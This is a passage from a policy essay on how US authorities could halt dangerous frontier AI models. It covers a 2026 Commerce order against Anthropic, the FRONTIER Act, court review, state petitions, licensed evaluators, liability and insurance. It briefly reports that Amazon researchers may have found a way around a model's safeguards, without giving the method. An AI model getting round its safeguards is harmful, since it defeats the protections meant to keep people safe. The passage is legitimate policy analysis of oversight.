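Later that June, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. Amazon had told the government that Amazon researchers might have found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models from June 12 until July 1. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The government hadn't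 published the order or its legal basis when Just Security analysed it. Obernolte and three other House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what risk justified the order, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced a month later, would give the power to stop a lab to the same office. The June order shows that the office can already interrupt a lab's business without explaining itself, but the act would require the secretary to tell Congress about every order within three days and to publish the final ones, with redactions. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

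An official could get around that limit by giving another reason, such as export control or the security of military supplies. The act therefore might not have prevented either of Anthropic's disputes. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the secretary couldn't use it against a danger from the government's lawful use of a model.

Wiblin thinks the most dangerous arrangement would put AI companies under the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence services. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who now restrain a president. A power to stop dangerous AI is much safer than a power to direct it, but an official who can threaten to stop a lab may be able to use that threat to bargain for the power to direct its AI.

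### How could several bodies share the power?

Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's speed with the leaked bill's independent judge. For example, it could let the commerce secretary stop a model immediately, but have the order lapse after ten days unless a court extended it. A mistaken or malicious order would set the lab back days instead of weeks, and a dangerous model wouldn't keep running while lawyers prepared the case.

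A judge can't act if the secretary never asks for an order, so Wiblin would let state attorneys general petition the court as well. Some already use general state law this way. By late October, eight states suing OpenAI had asked for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue labs for fines but couldn't seek an emergency order.

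More petitioners would also mean more bad petitions. If each of 50 attorneys general had a 2% chance of bringing an unjustified case in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. That would be intolerable if each could stop a lab alone, but it is much less of a problem if they can only ask a judge to do so, because the judge can reject a weak case quickly.

Licensed evaluators could supply the evidence. Bullock expects unlicensed ones to compete by offering labs the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary for AI security license evaluators and revoke their licences. For the largest developers, an evaluator would judge whether the safeguards are good enough as well as whether the company follows its own framework, so a lab couldn't pass by making vague promises.

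The standard is still loose, because safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a lab can always predict enormous benefits. The act also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. This might attract more evaluators, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

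Liability gives some power to the people a model harms. If courts make a lab pay for the damage it causes, the lab has a reason to be careful even where no regulator is watching. Amodei would keep companies liable for negligence even if they followed every AI regulation, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability. Khan replies that OpenAI states this only as a principle. Someone would still have to settle what counts as reasonable care and how a victim could prove that a particular model caused the harm.

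A law could also require labs to carry insurance before they train or use a frontier model, as American nuclear plants must before they operate. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident in a year, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million for that year, and a lab that halved the risk could pay half as much. An insurer could in effect stop a model by refusing to cover it, so no official would need a new power to do so.

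None of the main federal proposals appears to require such insurance. Insurers have almost no record of frontier AI accidents to base prices on, and they would probably cap payouts. They could make labs more careful about accidents that cost billions of dollars, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that cost trillions.
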